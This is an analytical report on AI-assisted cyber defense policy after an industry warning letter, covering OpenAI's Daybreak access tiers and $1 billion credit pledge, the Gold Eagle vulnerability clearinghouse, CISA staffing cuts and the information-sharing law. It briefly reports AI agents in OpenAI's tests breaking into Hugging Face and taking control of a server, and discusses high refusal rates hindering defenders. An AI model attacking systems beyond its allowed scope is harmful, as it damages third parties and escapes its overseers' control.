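OpenAI monitors how customers use the models, but its public rules give little detail about what it looks for or when a person steps in. It also urges but doesn't require customers to use auto-review in Codex, its coding tool. Before an agent does something that needs special permission, auto-review examines the action and can block it if it looks destructive.

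This seems lenient after the events of July. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were working for OpenAI, a user whose identity and purpose nobody would have questioned. Checking who a customer is can keep criminals out, but it doesn't stop an honest customer's agent from attacking the wrong target. To prevent that, customers need barriers around the agent and someone who reads the alerts. OpenAI advises Daybreak users to keep such agents away from the open internet and to test the barriers regularly.

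### The lost accounts

Five researchers outside the United States and Europe said on 19 August that they had lost their Daybreak Blue access, TechCrunch reported. On its support page, OpenAI says it "corrected a technical issue in our verification process" and removed access from the affected individual accounts. It adds, "This was our error," and apologizes.

OpenAI describes the removals as part of the correction, which suggests that the faulty process had approved people it shouldn't have. If so, the researchers lost access because the process had been fixed. OpenAI doesn't explain what the fault was or whether the researchers' countries had anything to do with it. Five complaints aren't enough to show that OpenAI was excluding people by region. A fault in how it checked certain countries' identity documents, for example, could have produced the same pattern by accident.

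OpenAI's handling of the aftermath is easier to criticize. Researchers who received an email about the problem can apply again, but OpenAI doesn't promise to restore their access. If it rejects them, they can't retry or appeal, and its support staff can't tell them why. A researcher could lose access to the model halfway through investigating a dangerous flaw and have nobody to ask about the decision. Letting researchers appeal to a person and giving them a reason for the decision would cost OpenAI little compared with the sums it has pledged since.

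### Is the gate worth its cost?

The case for restricting access has become stronger since the letter appeared. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time on AISI's hardened network, while GPT-6 Astra and the later GPT-6.2 Astra both succeeded in every completed run. If OpenAI had given everyone either Astra model without its safeguards, criminals would have received it on the same day as hospitals, leaving no defenders' window for that model. A developer can also close the account of a customer who misuses a model, but it can't take back an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

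But this protection also hinders honest defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many of them faced high refusal rates across frontier models. Hugging Face had the same problem in July and switched to an open-weight model. Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (2026) described security researchers leaving American models for open ones, some of them Chinese, because the safeguards interfered with their work. The American developers then can no longer see what those researchers are doing or learn from them.

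Restrictions also become less useful over time. If open-weight models trail the frontier by about four months, a criminal who can't get GPT-6.2 Astra today may have something similar in the spring. The restrictions would then mostly inconvenience people who follow the rules. OpenAI's tiers partly allow for this, since Blue users get fewer refusals from GPT-5.6 Sol but not from the newest models. It would be better if OpenAI told defenders in advance when a model will move to the more open tier.

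OpenAI's cybersecurity action plan lists both "Democratizing cyber defense" and "Preserving visibility and control in deployment" among its five pillars. The two aims compete, because every additional check excludes some honest people. On balance, the danger from the newest models justifies strict checks for anyone who wants to use them to build exploits, but people who are refused should get a reason and a chance to appeal.

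The restrictions on the strongest models may hardly affect a small water utility. It mostly needs help reviewing code, checking settings and choosing what to repair first, and the public models already do much of that. Its bigger obstacles are money and staff, not permission to use the restricted models. The restrictions have more effect on independent researchers and small security firms, who find flaws in other people's software.

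### A billion dollars in credits

OpenAI announced its $1 billion commitment on 3 September, a week after the letter. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pledges $1bn to Bring its AI Cybersecurity Tools to Essential Services* linked it to the signatories' request that frontier AI companies provide access and practical support. The commitment is a substantial response to that request. The money is for organizations with limited security resources, including water and power utilities, state and local governments, smaller banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. OpenAI started the effort in the United States and wants recipients to use the full amount within six months, by about March 2027.

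OpenAI's $1 billion pledge covers subsidized access to Daybreak, training, technical support and partnerships, but the company gave no breakdown. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* describes the pledge as credit toward OpenAI's own products, and OpenAI advertises "$1 billion in Daybreak credits".

Credit is worth less than cash to a utility, which can't use it to hire an electrician, replace an old pump controller or try a competitor's model. If OpenAI's prices include a profit, credit also costs the company less than its face value, and unused credit costs it almost nothing. "Subsidized" may also mean that some recipients still pay part of the price.

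Even so, the amount is far larger than the earlier offers.

| Offer | Value | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Cybersecurity Grant Program | $10 million in credits | Companies and others that help secure software |
| Anthropic's Project Glasswing | Up to $100 million in credits | Selected partners |
| OpenAI's help after attacks on US water systems | Up to $1 million in credits, access and technical help | Affected states and utilities |
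| OpenAI's support for open source | $17 million in credits and direct support | Maintainers and groups that work with them |
| OpenAI's September pledge | $1 billion in access, training and support | Essential services and others with few resources |

The $10 million dates from the early months of Trusted Access for Cyber. OpenAI gave the first grants to Socket and Semgrep, two companies that make tools for checking software. The September pledge is 100 times as large and is meant for organizations that run essential services, so it better suits the problem the signatories describe.

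The United States has about 50,000 community water systems. If OpenAI divided the entire $1 billion equally among them, each would get about $20,000. A typical run of GPT-6.2 Astra on AISI's test network cost $168, so each system could pay for nearly 120 runs. That is a lot of testing for a small utility, but $20,000 wouldn't cover a technician's salary for a year.

The six-month target fits the signatories' warning that time is short, but it may not give a public utility enough time. If the utility's board meets once a month and its lawyers need two months to approve a new supplier, half the period could pass before anyone uses the model. The target is also measured in credits used, and a utility could use many of them scanning old code without fixing anything.

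OpenAI has published little about how much help it has delivered. On its Daybreak page, it invites organizations to "register their interest" and reports detailed results for open-source projects, but doesn't say how much of the billion utilities have used. The figure of 2,000 approved organizations and workspaces dates from the day of the pledge, and OpenAI's examples of users were security companies, defense organizations and law enforcement.

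In the same announcement, OpenAI mentioned a meeting with utilities from 40 states and the District of Columbia that together serve more than half the US population. Help Net Security pointed out that this figure counts utilities that attended the meeting. Readers can also learn little about small towns from it, because a few large companies can serve tens of millions of people.

### A pilot and 35 products

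OpenAI is testing one way to reach smaller organizations, in partnership with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), run by the Center for Internet Security. MS-ISAC warns thousands of public bodies, including schools, public hospitals and utilities, about current attacks and helps them respond to incidents. Many of these bodies already know MS-ISAC, which should make it easier for them to accept an unfamiliar AI product.

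The pilot gives a first group of public agencies and water systems access to Daybreak, training and direct help. Their staff learn to check whether the model's findings are real, decide which ones matter and organize the repairs. This seems the most promising part of the September announcement, because findings tend to pile up at these stages. Help Net Security noted that OpenAI hadn't disclosed the size of the group. If the group has 20 organizations, the pilot can show whether the method works, but most of MS-ISAC's members will have to wait.

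OpenAI's partners also announced more than 35 products and services that use its security models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands* explains that partners such as Cisco and Okta can build the models into customers' existing software or run a service for them. Customers who choose a service don't need to learn to use the model.

Under the conditions in OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), the partner has access to the model but doesn't pass it on to the customer. The two agree on what the partner may test before the work begins. Depending on the job, the partner may also have to keep logs and have a person oversee the work. A town without security staff could therefore benefit from a Red model without qualifying for Red itself.

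But the utility would need to hire the partner. OpenAI announced these products mainly for "enterprise defenders", and partners such as Accenture and IBM usually work for large organizations. The announcement doesn't say whether a utility can spend its credits on a partner's fee. If it can't, the poorest utilities may be unable to afford the service that would best make up for their missing staff.

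### Ukraine and NATO

On 23 September, OpenAI announced that it would give Ukraine's government access to Daybreak to protect civilian infrastructure. Ukraine's national response team handled nearly 6,000 cyber incidents in 2025, including attacks on hospitals, energy companies and telecommunications. *'Ukraine is already on the front line'* (Stan, 2026), citing the BBC, reports that the access is free and includes GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI already had a much stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, by then, so the reported terms don't show that Ukraine got the best one available.

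InternetUA's *OpenAI надасть Україні систему Daybreak* (2026), which summarizes the BBC's report, quotes two outside experts. Rafe Pilling of Sophos, a company that partners with OpenAI on Daybreak, welcomed anything that strengthens Ukraine's capable but overloaded defenders. Jamie MacColl of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense and security research institute, said that large technology companies support Ukraine partly out of altruism and partly to get valuable data and intelligence. Few places offer a better view of how a capable state attacks power grids and hospitals. MacColl also said that Ukraine already had AI tools from OpenAI's competitors, including Google, which should make it less dependent on OpenAI.

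OpenAI's work with NATO was already under way when it became public on 17 November. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that NATO's core institutions get its models through the alliance's communications agency, the NCIA, and have used up to 300 billion tokens a month. A token is a piece of text, on average a little shorter than an English word. Three hundred billion tokens is roughly the length of two million novels, but much of that text is probably repetition because an agent reads the same files again and again.

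"Up to" refers to the busiest month, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI says NATO uses AI tools to help defend allied networks* (2026) noted that OpenAI didn't specify the period. NATO is using the models heavily, but a large token count could come from useful work or from agents repeating steps without making progress. The cost depends on the price per token, which varies greatly between models. At an assumed average of $1 per million tokens, the busiest month would have cost $300,000, and at $5, $1.5 million.

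Zorz (2026) reports in *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens* that French, German and Polish agencies have access too. In NATO's Crossed Swords exercise, participants used Daybreak to build and test agents for cyber operations, with an emphasis on keeping people in charge. These are among the best-staffed defenders in Europe, and they can check and use what a model finds. That makes them sensible early users, but we can learn little from their experience about how a rural hospital would manage.

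### Tools without staff, and a single supplier

Axios cautioned after the September pledge that wider access and training don't solve all the problems that have troubled critical infrastructure for decades, and that AI will probably make some of them worse. Credits for model use also don't supply the skilled workers that many critical infrastructure operators lack.

The invented utility described earlier can fix 20 weaknesses a month. With $20,000 in credits, its staff could have a model examine all 600 weaknesses, suggest which are the worst and draft the repairs. If the drafts save time, the staff might fix 25 or 30 a month. But someone still has to check and install each repair, and if that person also answers the phones and fixes the printers, the model's list may go unused. Some of the money would do more good if it paid for wages or a technician shared among several towns.

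Dependence on one supplier causes problems more slowly. A comment in the newsletter AInauten called the pledge a real opportunity for utilities and hospitals, but warned that an organization that builds its defenses around one company will have a weak position in later negotiations. It advised utilities and hospitals to check how long the offer lasts, who can see their data and how they could leave. A utility that starts using free credits in December and builds its routine around them could face a bill in March, just as its staff have got used to the tool.

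Defenders can also lose access to a model for reasons other than price. The researchers who lost their accounts in August hadn't been asked to pay more. OpenAI also replaces its models quickly. It will withdraw GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API on 1 February 2027, about a month before the six months of subsidized access are due to end, and customers who built tools around that model will have to adapt them to another one.

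Larger organizations have begun to protect themselves. Zorz reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency and its response team used several companies' frontier models to review 27 software projects. The NCIA's general manager, Dylan Browne, said that studying its use of tokens would help the agency "evaluate competing solutions and make informed procurement decisions". A utility with one computer specialist can't run such a comparison, but MS-ISAC could do it once and share the results with all its members.

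## What have governments done about the letter's requests?

The United States had already begun work on much of what the signatories ask of governments. President Donald Trump signed an executive order on AI and security 12 weeks before the letter appeared. A federal clearinghouse for software flaws, which he had ordered, opened six weeks before the letter. Since the letter appeared, Congress has extended the law that protects companies when they share information about attacks, but only until 11 December. There is no sign that the extension was a response to the letter.

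### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order on 2 June. It gave agencies 30 days to take several steps on cyber defense, according to *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), an analysis by the law firm K&L Gates. The Treasury Department had to form the clearinghouse, which would collect vulnerability reports from many sources and coordinate repairs. CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, had to issue binding instructions to speed up the defense of federal networks. It also had to help other organizations get defensive tools, including frontier models where appropriate. The order names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples.

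This last instruction comes close to the request for defensive AI in the letter that OpenAI published.

The order also gave agencies 60 days to design classified tests to determine which models count as "covered frontier models", and to negotiate with developers for access to those models before release. Officials could then learn what a model can do before criminals can use it. Developers can refuse, because the access is voluntary and the order rules out mandatory licensing. At the end of July, K&L Gates described this framework as still developing.

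In June the Trump administration forced Anthropic to take Claude Fable 5 and its Mythos models offline over security worries, then relaxed the order weeks later, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Defenders who relied on those models may have lost access to them in the meantime. The signatories ask governments to expand trusted access faster, but they don't ask for assurance that a government won't suddenly cut it off.

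Days after the order, CISA issued a directive giving federal civilian agencies as little as three days to patch the most dangerous flaws, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). That may still be too long once a researcher has published a proof of concept. Utilities, hospitals and software companies don't have to follow the directive.

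### How Gold Eagle handles a report

The clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, opened on 14 July, 12 days after the order's deadline. The Treasury manages it, with help from CISA and the Defense Department. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted that the administration hadn't said which agency would oversee daily operations.

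In the pump example, two utilities and a researcher might each find the same flaw with an AI model and report it to Gold Eagle. The software would have to match the three reports to one flaw, and someone would have to confirm that the flaw is real. A team of government and industry engineers would then judge how urgent it is compared with the other flaws in the queue. A White House official told reporters that these engineers would also work on fixes, and that the government would use frontier models, including Mythos, to look for more flaws.

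If the report meets the requirements for coordinated disclosure, it becomes a case in VINCE, an online platform where the person who found the flaw can work with the manufacturer and a neutral coordinator. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has coordinated disclosures since 1988, runs the platform. The manufacturer writes a patch, and Gold Eagle's staff are supposed to tell the utilities that use the software about it. On launch day, the staff were still building a way to distribute such information without leaking unpatched flaws, The Record reported.

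VINCE has been in use since 2020, although CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* describes it as a new platform and shortens its name to "VINTS". The AI-assisted sorting that comes before it is new. CISA presents Gold Eagle as a supplement to existing private and community efforts, according to Jamison's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026). CISA still tells people to send ordinary reports straight to VINCE, according to guidance quoted in the law firm Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026).

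Nobody has to report a flaw to Gold Eagle, and its staff can't make a manufacturer fix one.

### Would a clearinghouse help?

Katie Moussouris, who had criticized AI developers in August for noticing their models' break-ins so late, saw some promise in a clearinghouse. She told Cybersecurity Dive (*AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, 2026) that it could turn "AI noise into defensive signal" by checking findings, removing duplicates and sending fixes to everyone affected. Dan Lorenc, chief executive of the software security firm Chainguard, was less worried about checking findings because he said organizations had become much better at telling real flaws from AI-generated nonsense.

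Judging by the AI companies' own figures, removing duplicates would probably save more work than filtering out false alarms, at least for reports from well-run programs. Anthropic's outside reviewers rejected few findings, while OpenAI's Defense Factory produced many duplicates.

But the longest delays come later, when maintainers have to write the patches. If Gold Eagle only sorts reports, maintainers will get a better-organized list but no help writing patches. The engineers the White House official described could help more, but at the launch the administration had not said how many there would be.

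Lorenc thought the government could help most by telling people about a vulnerability and what to do about it. Officials know which industries hostile states and criminal gangs are targeting, and a volunteer maintainer usually doesn't. Advice about which flaws attackers are likely to use could help a utility that can't fix everything in time more than another list would.

Moussouris doubted that the CERT Coordination Center had the money for enough analysts, so reports could wait for weeks or months. She also warned that a central store of unpatched flaws would be "a juicy target for adversaries". That worry looked more serious in late November, when an intruder got into some of the systems at FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that investigates financial crime. Bracken (2026), in *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate*, reports that the bureau took some of its systems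 offline. Bracken does not connect the breach to Gold Eagle or show that the intruder used AI, but Treasury, which manages the clearinghouse, has had trouble protecting its own data.

Alex Stamos, chief security officer at Corridor, saw no need for the project, saying that the private sector was already doing the job well and that the government should rebuild CISA, which Congress had given this role. Corridor sells security for AI-written code, so it may gain if the work stays with private companies. Still, there is a real risk that the project will duplicate other work, because IBM and Red Hat, the Linux Foundation and Chainguard had all started their own coordination projects in the preceding months.

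The White House said at the launch that Gold Eagle had begun to receive and rank vulnerabilities. Almost five months later, there appear to be no public figures for the reports it has received, the flaws it has confirmed or the patches that followed. In August, Moussouris urged the government to establish a baseline, "or nobody will ever know if this helped".

### Why a bank might keep quiet

A bank that reports a weakness in its own systems gives the government evidence that its security was poor. *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) quotes a lawyer who warned that such a report could expose the bank to regulators or lawsuits. Shane Barney, the security chief at Keeper Security, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* that companies needed clearer protection. Companies may be especially reluctant to report a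 flaw that has no fix yet.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 provides the main protection. It lets companies that meet its conditions share information about threats with the government or one another without risking certain lawsuits or antitrust claims. It also exempts what they share with the government from freedom of information requests. A senior White House official said in July that without the law, Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged".

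The law's original ten-year term ended in September 2025, and Congress has renewed it only for short periods since.

| Period | Were the protections in force? |
|---|---|
| 1 October to 12 November 2025 | No |
| Mid-November 2025 to 30 January 2026 | Yes, under a first extension |
| 31 January to 3 February 2026 | No |
| February to 30 September 2026 | Yes, under a second extension |
| 1 October to 11 December 2026 | Yes, under a third extension |

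The latest extension of the protections came in a temporary government funding bill, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported on 1 September in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*. In early December, the protections had only days left.

Most of the people involved want a longer renewal. The House of Representatives included a ten-year extension in its version of the annual defense bill, but the Senate did not. Trump's cyber officials have asked for a simple renewal. Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, has blocked a long-term renewal unless Congress also bars federal officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. According to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), Senator Gary Peters accuses Paul of confusing the law with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which is also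 called CISA. Paul's complaint is about the agency's past contacts with social media companies.

On 1 November, 35 business groups urged congressional negotiators to adopt the House's extension. In *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, Starks (2026) quotes their warning that AI is "collapsing the window between the discovery of a weakness and its use". Their argument closely resembles the one in the August letter, though Starks doesn't mention the letter.

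The uncertainty seems to have done less damage so far than the business groups fear. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, whose member companies exchange threat information, told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change" in sharing, though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged newcomers. The alliance's members were already sharing information, but Gold Eagle, the new clearinghouse, needs reports from banks and utilities that have never shared before. The law may therefore matter more to Gold Eagle than to the alliance.

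A long renewal would still leave some doubts. K&L Gates warns that a report sent through a university-run platform might not qualify as sharing with the federal government. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported on 20 November that threats specific to AI are difficult to report under the law because it predates generative AI. Daniel wants Congress to add terms such as distillation attacks, in which someone trains a model on another model's answers to copy its abilities.

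The government also hasn't finished a rule that would require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious incidents to CISA. CISA missed its legal deadline in October 2025, and the rule has been under review at the White House since 1 October 2026, Bureaucracy Times reports. Compulsory reports could show whether attacks on small utilities are rising, which CrowdStrike's figures can't.

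### Fewer people at CISA

The signatories ask governments to strengthen their existing channels for working with industry. In the United States, CISA runs many of those channels, and the Trump administration had weakened the agency before the letter appeared. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the administration ended an important arrangement for collaboration and froze many partnerships with infrastructure operators. Cybersecurity Integration Digest's *What workforce changes is CISA experiencing?* (2026), a news summary, put the staff losses at a third of the workforce in May. It gives no headcount, so the figure is rough.

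The cuts also affected CISA's advice to policymakers. In Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026), Daniel said the agency would normally help them understand how threats were changing but lacked "the bench strength" to do so. Jen Easterly, a former CISA director, wanted the agency to work with AI developers, software companies and infrastructure operators to find and fix the most serious flaws. Both commented in May, before Trump gave CISA a part in the clearinghouse.

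By October, CISA was sending out fewer alerts, Daniel told Roll Call. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the national vulnerability database, was also adding context to only some published vulnerabilities instead of all of them. Daniel blamed both changes on lower "staffing and dollars." They come at a bad time, because the number of published flaws is rising quickly and small organizations often rely on free government information to decide which ones to fix.

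Roll Call also reported that the White House had asked for deeper cuts to CISA. The administration was moving away from what the signatories requested on this point, both before and after they wrote the letter.

Gold Eagle may make up for part of the loss, since software can remove duplicate reports faster than a person can. But it can't visit a water plant or help the staff there plan a shutdown. At the Black Hat conference in August, Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, called for "ruthless prioritization", which is sensible advice both for his audience and for CISA, now that it has fewer people.

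### Money for essential services

Federal agencies have offered essential services more tools and advice, but there is less evidence that they have offered money. K&L Gates expects small hospitals, banks and utilities to get better access to AI tools through CISA, but its account of the order mentions no funds for staff or equipment. The largest known offer to utilities since August is OpenAI's $1 billion pledge, and the MS-ISAC pilot also depends on OpenAI's models.

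On 10 August, California announced an AI Cyber Defense Program to help find vulnerabilities, strengthen networks and respond to incidents in state systems and critical infrastructure. The program is close to the practical support that the signatories describe, but *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* does not state its budget. New York's financial regulator advised the companies it oversees to check whether they need to find and fix flaws faster.

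Federal bank regulators described their efforts to a House committee on 1 December. John Crews, who chairs the National Credit Union Administration, said its 2027 budget proposal included "additional substantial investment in cybersecurity". The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, had hired a new security chief and, in November, published a framework for supervising banks' use of AI. These steps mostly concern the regulators' own systems and their supervision of banks, so a small credit union would still have to pay for its own repairs.

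Maxine Waters, the committee's senior Democrat, doubted that the regulators were taking the threat seriously and pointed to the FinCEN breach. She said that from January, when her party takes over, Congress would no longer "turn a blind eye to cyber threats". In his account of the hearing, Bracken mentions neither the letter nor any specific funding plan from her or the regulators.

### Britain, the European Union and joint work

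Governments were cooperating across borders before the signatories asked them to. The Five Eyes issued a joint warning in June, and on 15 July US, British, Dutch and Japanese bodies published CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026). An organization that follows such a guide gives researchers a safe way to report flaws to it directly rather than through a national clearinghouse. Later in July, the British and American AI institutes tested Kimi K3 together.

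The European Union's reporting duties for manufacturers took effect two weeks after the letter, but they come from the Cyber Resilience Act, which the EU adopted in 2024. European authorities will receive reports that companies might prefer not to make, but only once attackers are already using a flaw. Gold Eagle is meant to catch flaws earlier, but it relies on volunteers. A country that wanted early and complete reports would probably need elements of both systems.

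The EU's own use of frontier models to review software projects spreads the benefits of AI more directly than giving every organization a model, because one review can help everyone who uses the software.

In Britain, the AI Security Institute's Zero Energy results and the National Cyber Security Centre's call for a response can help organizations judge how urgent the problem is, but neither funds repairs.

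Ukraine and NATO have also widened trusted access, by accepting OpenAI's models for their own cyber defenders. OpenAI still decides which models to offer them and on what terms.

### Costs for attackers

Executive Order 14409 has provisions on criminal enforcement, and K&L Gates says Gold Eagle left the Justice Department's existing priorities unchanged. The FBI blamed North Korea for the Binance theft, which could support sanctions or criminal charges. But North Korea is already under heavy sanctions, so being named is unlikely to deter it much.

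Stricter enforcement could also frighten researchers who look for flaws to report them. Since 2022, the Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith researchers under the main federal hacking law. K&L Gates points out that this is only a policy, which any administration can change. It doesn't stop companies from suing researchers, and it doesn't affect state laws. The signatories want more authorized testing, and Congress could make that safer by turning the policy into law and extending it to civil lawsuits.

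## Do the signatories have a conflict of interest?

Many of them do. OpenAI and Anthropic build models that can break into computers, and many other signatories sell products meant to stop such attacks. These interests could have led them to exaggerate the danger, recommend remedies that earn them money, and leave out remedies that would cost them money. There is better evidence of bias in the remedies than in the account of the danger. Government agencies with nothing to sell describe similar threats, but the signatories ask governments for money without proposing any binding rules for AI developers.

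The letter's warning may well be right, and readers can check the evidence for it. Its recommendations deserve more suspicion where the signatories stand to profit from them.

### "An arsonist selling fire extinguishers"

The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen attacked the letter on the day it appeared. In *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI ‘Warning’ Letter*, JB Branch, who directs the group's work on federal AI policy, accused the companies of releasing powerful systems, fighting regulation and then crying for help "when the dangers they helped create come knocking".

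John Gallagher of Viakoo told SiliconANGLE that a developer looks "kind of like an arsonist selling fire extinguishers" when it releases more capable models while warning of disaster within months.

Gallagher's point about timing looked stronger five days after the letter appeared, when Axios reported that OpenAI would soon release the much more capable GPT-6 Astra. Only approved users got the full version, but rivals can still learn from a restricted version, for instance by training their own models on its answers.

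The signatories' wording also invites the criticism. They attribute the coming attacks to "models around the world" and don't mention that models from two of the signatories had entered other companies' systems that same year.

The comparison to an arsonist is unfair in one respect, because an arsonist can prevent the fire, while a water utility would still be in danger if OpenAI stopped work tomorrow. Moonshot and DeepSeek have already published models that are good at hacking, and no American company can withdraw them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

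If the leading developers all slowed down, the next jump in hacking ability would reach everyone later, including criminals. But the developers of open-weight models might not slow down with them, and the defenders' lead would then shrink. It is hard to predict which effect would matter more to a utility.

Foreign competition may explain why OpenAI builds models that can hack, but it is a poor excuse for what happened in July, when the company resumed its tests two days after discovering that agents had taken control of a server.

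TechInformed lists Hugging Face, which those agents attacked, among the signatories. Hugging Face had more reason than most to resent OpenAI, so its signature suggests that it takes the danger seriously. But OpenAI has given Hugging Face trusted access to its models, so Hugging Face isn't entirely independent.

Even Branch doesn't dispute the danger. In an earlier statement printed by the progressive news site Common Dreams, he wrote that "cybersecurity experts are sounding the alarm" while AI companies raced to release stronger models. He criticizes the letter over remedies, arguing that companies asking for urgent government action should also accept binding rules, independent oversight and accountability. That argument works only if the warning is broadly true.

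### Selling the remedy

According to SiliconANGLE, most of the vendors that signed the letter already sell AI security products. The letter could bring them business fairly directly. In the text OpenAI published, the signatories want governments to pay for cyber defense and to give hospitals, water utilities and local governments AI tools and support "through trusted security providers and partners", and many of the signatories are such providers.

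Some signatories could earn money from the same sale. Palo Alto Networks said in August that it would use OpenAI's models inside its customers' systems. If a state bought that service for a hospital, both companies could profit.

Branch expected that the industry's plan would further enrich Silicon Valley without protecting the public from how companies develop AI, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants*. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security, who wanted free services for poor towns, told CPO Magazine that many of these companies make billions of dollars from the security community.

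A town with $50,000 to protect its water plant could subscribe to an AI security service, or it could pay a technician to take old controllers off the internet and set up backups. The signatories recommend both kinds of work, but many of them earn money only from the first. The town would be wise to get advice from someone who sells neither.

The commercial motive is weaker for some signatories than for others. Visa, Citi and General Motors buy a lot of security, and they gain little if customers overspend on it. Their signatures are therefore somewhat better evidence of real concern than those of security vendors. The three companies would still benefit if governments paid to protect the hospitals, utilities and smaller banks they deal with.

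The signatories also include OpenAI's competitors. Anthropic and Google would have little reason to help OpenAI advertise Daybreak, so the letter probably wasn't just marketing for OpenAI. But competitors can share an interest in a bigger market, and a warning about cyberattacks could increase demand for all of their products.

The best answer comes from organizations that don't sell AI defenses, such as the Five Eyes agencies, which gave their warning in June, and the US agencies behind the August advisory on industrial controllers. An alarming report can help an agency compete for funding, but the agency doesn't get paid when a utility buys an AI model. These agencies' reports support the signatories' warning, but they give much less support to the idea that AI products should come before staff and basic repairs.

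Many of the letter's critics, including Gallagher, also have something to sell. Diana Kelley, who told SiliconANGLE that AI agents make old weaknesses considerably more dangerous, is the security chief at Noma Security, which sells protection for such agents. Many people who know enough about attacks to comment on them work in the security industry.

Statements that hurt the company making them deserve extra weight. For example, OpenAI described its own missed warnings in detail in its account of the July attack, while state attorneys general were demanding answers about the incident.

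### Missing from the letter

The signatories ask AI companies to monitor their agents and make them traceable, but they don't propose any law requiring this. They also don't propose mandatory tests, outside audits, a duty to report incidents or liability for damage.

OpenAI had gone further than the letter in its own cybersecurity action plan, which lists "Strengthening security around frontier cyber capabilities" as one of five pillars. The closest requests in the letter concern monitoring, traceable agents and authorized testing. It would have been natural to ask every developer to isolate its tests properly, since badly isolated tests had led to several break-ins over the summer.

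The signatories leave a similar gap when they blame "longstanding bugs" and "insecure and unpatched software" without mentioning the companies that wrote the software. Microsoft, Oracle and Cisco, whose products run in offices around the world, all signed. A law that made software companies pay for damage caused by defects in their products would give them a strong reason to release fewer defects, but it would also cost them money.

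The choice of remedies may have an innocent explanation. More than 100 companies had to agree on the text, and they probably disagree about regulation. A proposal for a licensing law might have led half of them not to sign. The need for agreement would also explain why the letter has no deadlines or sums of money. Even so, a reader who wants to know what governments should do gets only the remedies that all the signatories could accept, and companies rarely accept rules that would cost them a lot.

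Some AI developers had already asked governments to regulate them and slow the pace of development, according to the New York Times article in The Irish Times about the letter. The letter does not include those requests.

### Does the industry lobby against rules?

Branch claims that the companies spend millions on lobbyists to weaken or block safeguards. They do spend millions on lobbying, according to federal disclosures for April to June 2026 compiled by Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics.

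| Company | Federal lobbying, second quarter | On the letter's list of 27 August |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Nearly $6 million | No |
| Alphabet | $5.3 million | Yes, through Google |
| Microsoft | About $3 million | Yes |
| Anthropic | $1.97 million | Yes |
| Nvidia | $1.25 million | No |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million | Yes |

The four companies on the list spent about $11.5 million in three months. Meta, the largest spender, isn't on the list, although Branch names it as one of the companies behind the warning.

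Spending on AI lobbying had been growing for some time. Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) reports that Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for work related to AI in 2025, with Microsoft, Meta and Google spending the most. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* found another jump in the third quarter of 2026, when the industry faced criticism from both parties and the prospect of more regulation. Meta alone spent $5.9 million that quarter, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

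US lobbying disclosure forms list how much a company spent and on which subjects, but the company doesn't have to reveal which side it took. The forms therefore don't show whether it spent the money supporting a safety law or opposing it.

Anthropic is the clearest exception to Branch's claim. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) lists export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards among the company's main lobbying subjects. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for requirements that frontier developers test their models, publish regular risk reports and hire independent evaluators. It points out that some of these requirements go further than existing laws in California and New York.

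Anthropic's framework would also let a federal law override state rules on the safety functions that law covers (preemption). The company wants this to be "surgical", leaving states free to regulate subjects such as child safety. A critic could object that a company can influence one federal law more easily than 50 state laws.

Other signatories may want much broader preemption. Tech Oversight, a group that campaigns against the power of large technology companies, claims that Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Microsoft are among those pushing for a blanket ban on state AI laws. It doesn't name Anthropic. Given the group's position, its claim needs checking against the companies' own proposals. If the claim is right, Branch's charge fits several of the letter's largest signatories well.

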